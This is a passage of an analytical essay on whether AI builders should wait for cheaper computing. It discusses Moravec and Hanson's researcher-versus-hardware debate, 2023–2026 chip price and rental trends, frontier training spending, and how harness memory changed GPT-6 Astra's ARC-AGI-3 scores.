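The argument counts against bringing up a machine like a child, with one program learning on one computer for 20 years. Projects that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it long before it grew up. To avoid this, its builders would have to either move what it had learned to new hardware and to a new design, which is harder, or shorten the 20 years, for instance by running many copies at once and combining their experience.

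### Fewer researchers, bigger machines

A group that doesn't want to wait for cheaper computers can buy more computing power now by spending less on other things. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec calculated the effect of firing AI researchers to pay for computers. He assumed that a researcher and a 100 MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that general AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would cost $200 million a year and achieve general AI in year 20, when the workstations become powerful enough.

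With fewer researchers, each gets a bigger machine, and the required speed arrives sooner. But Moravec divided only the money already going to hardware. Firing people also frees their salaries, which the last two columns add to the hardware budget.

| Researchers | Machine power each | Moravec's date | Power with saved salaries | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | year 20 | 1 | year 20 |
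| 500 | 2 | year 19 | 3 | year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | year 17 | 15 | year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | year 14 | 199 | year 12.4 |

Even in the extreme case, adding the salaries to the hardware budget gains only about another year, because it can at most double that budget. The dates also contain a smaller error and should all be nearly a year later. Going from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes almost 20 doublings, so a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS in year 1 gets there near the end of year 20.

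Moravec rejected the plan because many advances in computing had depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His figures support him strongly. A thousand researchers put in 20,000 person-years by year 20, while ten put in 140 by year 14. The ten together have also done only about a sixty-fourth of the computing for experiments that the thousand would have done by year 20. The hardware budget is the same each year in his version, so concentrating it makes each machine bigger without adding computing, and stopping six years early loses the years when computing is cheapest.

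Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He wanted what economists call a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Suppose, for example, that discoveries per year are proportional to

R^a · M^(1−a)

where R is the number of researchers, M is their total machine power and a is the importance of people. If people and machines matter equally (a = 0.5), ten researchers with all the money make only 14% as many discoveries as the thousand. If people matter very little (a = 0.1), they make 17% more. So the best size for the group depends on a number that Moravec didn't have.

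Researchers still don't know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, data and computing. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress in much the way Hanson wanted, with labour and experimental compute as separate inputs. They list these spending shares among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish them.

Hanson also pointed out that if a researcher's output didn't fall as others joined, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day hardware became cheap enough. This extreme plan applies the waiting rule to a whole field. It fails because discoveries build on one another, so a million people starting on the same day would still need the result of the first experiment before they could do the second.

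### Chip prices, rents and spending

The waiting rule depends on the doubling time for performance per dollar, which hasn't been steady in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling every year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the main supplier. The table applies each rate to the ten-year job.

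| Growth in price-performance | Threshold | Best plan for a ten-year job | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 17 years | Start at once | 120 months |
| 49% a year | 30 months | Wait 42 months, run for 30 | 72 months |
| Doubling every 18 months | 26 months | Wait 40 months, run for 26 | 66 months |
| Doubling every year | 17 months | Wait 34 months, run for 17 | 51 months |

A buyer looking at the first 18 months of data would have concluded that waiting was useless, but waiting began to bring large benefits soon afterward. Epoch's figures are also based on each chip's peak speed and an estimated purchase price, and they end in December 2025.

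Chip rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that hourly rents had risen since January by 35% for Nvidia's H100, 160% for its successor, the H200, and 120% for the newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Someone who put off a job that needed $1 million of H100 time in January would have paid $1.35 million for it by October.

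The level of rents is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 that month. The highest of these prices is 64% above the lowest for the same chip.

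Rising demand and a shortage of memory have both pushed up prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in the spring and attributed it to a rush for chips after use of AI models, including Anthropic's, surged. Techzine's *OVH expects cloud prices to rise in 2026* explains that manufacturers moved production to the more profitable memory used in AI chips, leaving less of every other kind. OVH, a French cloud company, expected the same server to cost 15 to 35% more in December 2026 than a year earlier. In August, The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* put the price of one Nvidia workstation card at $16,000, up from $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

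Moore's law has little bearing on such shortages. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, fast memory and advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Advanced packaging is the step that joins memory and processor into one unit.

A team may still be right to wait during a shortage, because the rule depends on future prices. At the recent trend, a doubling of prices cancels about 1.7 years of progress. If the shortage ends and prices return to the old trend, they will fall unusually fast for a while, so the middle of a shortage is a bad time to buy anything that can wait. But the team has to guess when the shortage will end, and in January 2026 many buyers probably expected rents to fall.

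The companies with the biggest models haven't waited. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute.

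Another analysis by Epoch AI attributes the growth to three changes. Each year, developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, 1.69 times as many of them, and runs that lasted 1.53 times as long. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth, and if the limit on run length holds, that third will soon disappear. Faster chips account for only about a quarter, and they aren't always cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much.

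Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, the quarterly figure is about 90 times the 2023 total. If chips improved by 49% a year, they would take more than 11 years to become 90 times as cost-effective. During the freeze, AI researchers had bought cheaper machines as prices fell. The AI companies of the 2020s spent more instead, so their progress is better evidence of the effect of growing budgets than of Moore's law.

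### The price of a fixed ability

Whether to wait also depends on the team's goal. A particular ability costs less to build every year, but being ahead of everyone else costs more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running AI models on standard tests. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. But they found that much of the progress in the best scores came from models that cost more to run. Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen. Given this wide range, a planner would be wise to use the low end.

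These prices fall much faster than chip prices because methods improve too. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better methods can also outweigh a shortage. If an answer takes a fifth of the computing it took last year and rents have doubled, it costs 40% as much. Something similar seems to be happening with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

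Suppose that training a model today costs $100 million. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, an equally good model will cost about $5 million in two years. If the cost of training the best models keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a frontier model will cost about $1.2 billion by then. A team that waits two years to train the same model would save 95% of the cost but fall further behind the frontier.

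A team with a small budget should therefore usually wait before training a model with abilities that existing models already have. It can rent one of those models in the meantime. But waiting only works if others keep training models, because the methods that make later models cheap come largely from their work. And if the team thinks everyone else has the wrong design, as Goertzel and Voss did, nobody else will do its experiments. Falling prices make those experiments cheaper, but the team still has to work out which ones to do.

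### One trained model or many modules

Cheaper computing favours designs that become more capable when given more of it. One option is a large trained model with added memory and tools, such as a search engine or a program that checks proofs. The other is a mind built from many separate, hand-designed modules for tasks such as seeing, reasoning and planning.

Suppose that programmers can build a module for $1 million, and that training a model to do the same job costs $4 million. If only chips improve, at 49% a year, training becomes cheaper in about three and a half years. If methods also improve threefold a year, it takes 11 months. The price of the module depends mainly on wages, which don't fall like this. Sutton makes much the same point but doesn't give a date. The comparison is weakened by the fact that AI models now write code, so hand-built modules are probably getting cheaper too,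 though someone still has to decide what each module should do.

Connecting the modules takes additional work. If 20 modules all affect one another, there are 190 pairs that might interfere, whereas 20 tools attached to one model need only 20 connections. Goertzel's Hyperon links its parts closely in the hope that the benefits will justify this work. Using a central model avoids most of it, because the model can learn to use a tool from a written description. But everything then passes through the model, so if it misinterprets a tool's output, the error may go undetected.

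GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the test as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. The model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

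The better memory also saved money, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in cases both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than in the standard harness at the maximum setting.

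The model mattered at least as much as the harness. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard harness, so changing the model gained 55 points and changing the harness then gained another 37. OpenAI had already tried similar memory settings with Sol, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If the tripling started from 7.8%, Sol reached about 23%, still far below Astra in the standard harness, so better memory would not have made up for the weaker model.

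None of this was a controlled test of compute. ARC Prize didn't give the two harnesses the same amount of computing, and the adapter changed both what the model remembered and how many tokens it used. Sol and Astra also differ in training, so their scores can't show whether more computing or better methods made the difference. A few hours of puzzles are also weak evidence of how well a system would work if it had to remember things for years.

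The adapter's simplicity is what matters for the choice between designs. As described, it only gives the model a way to keep its own work, with no special module for working out rules or planning moves. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Builders of systems like Soar and Cyc would have written a separate part for that, in a language they had designed themselves. Here the trained model produced the symbols when it needed them.

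Hand-built programs remain better for jobs with exact rules. A large language model uses billions of operations on a single token, while an ordinary program can add two numbers in one instruction and never gets the sum wrong. A sensible design has the model call ordinary programs for such jobs when needed. These programs are modules too, but people know how to specify and test each one separately. Goertzel had difficulty because people don't know how to do that for a part that forms new concepts.

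A team that takes this route doesn't need to wait for cheaper computing. It can rent a model now and work on the tools, the stored records and the tests of whether the system works, all of which should still be useful when a better or cheaper model comes out. The memory software is riskier to build on. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, and Astra scored 37 points lower without them, so a team that relies on them could lose a lot if it switches to another company's model.
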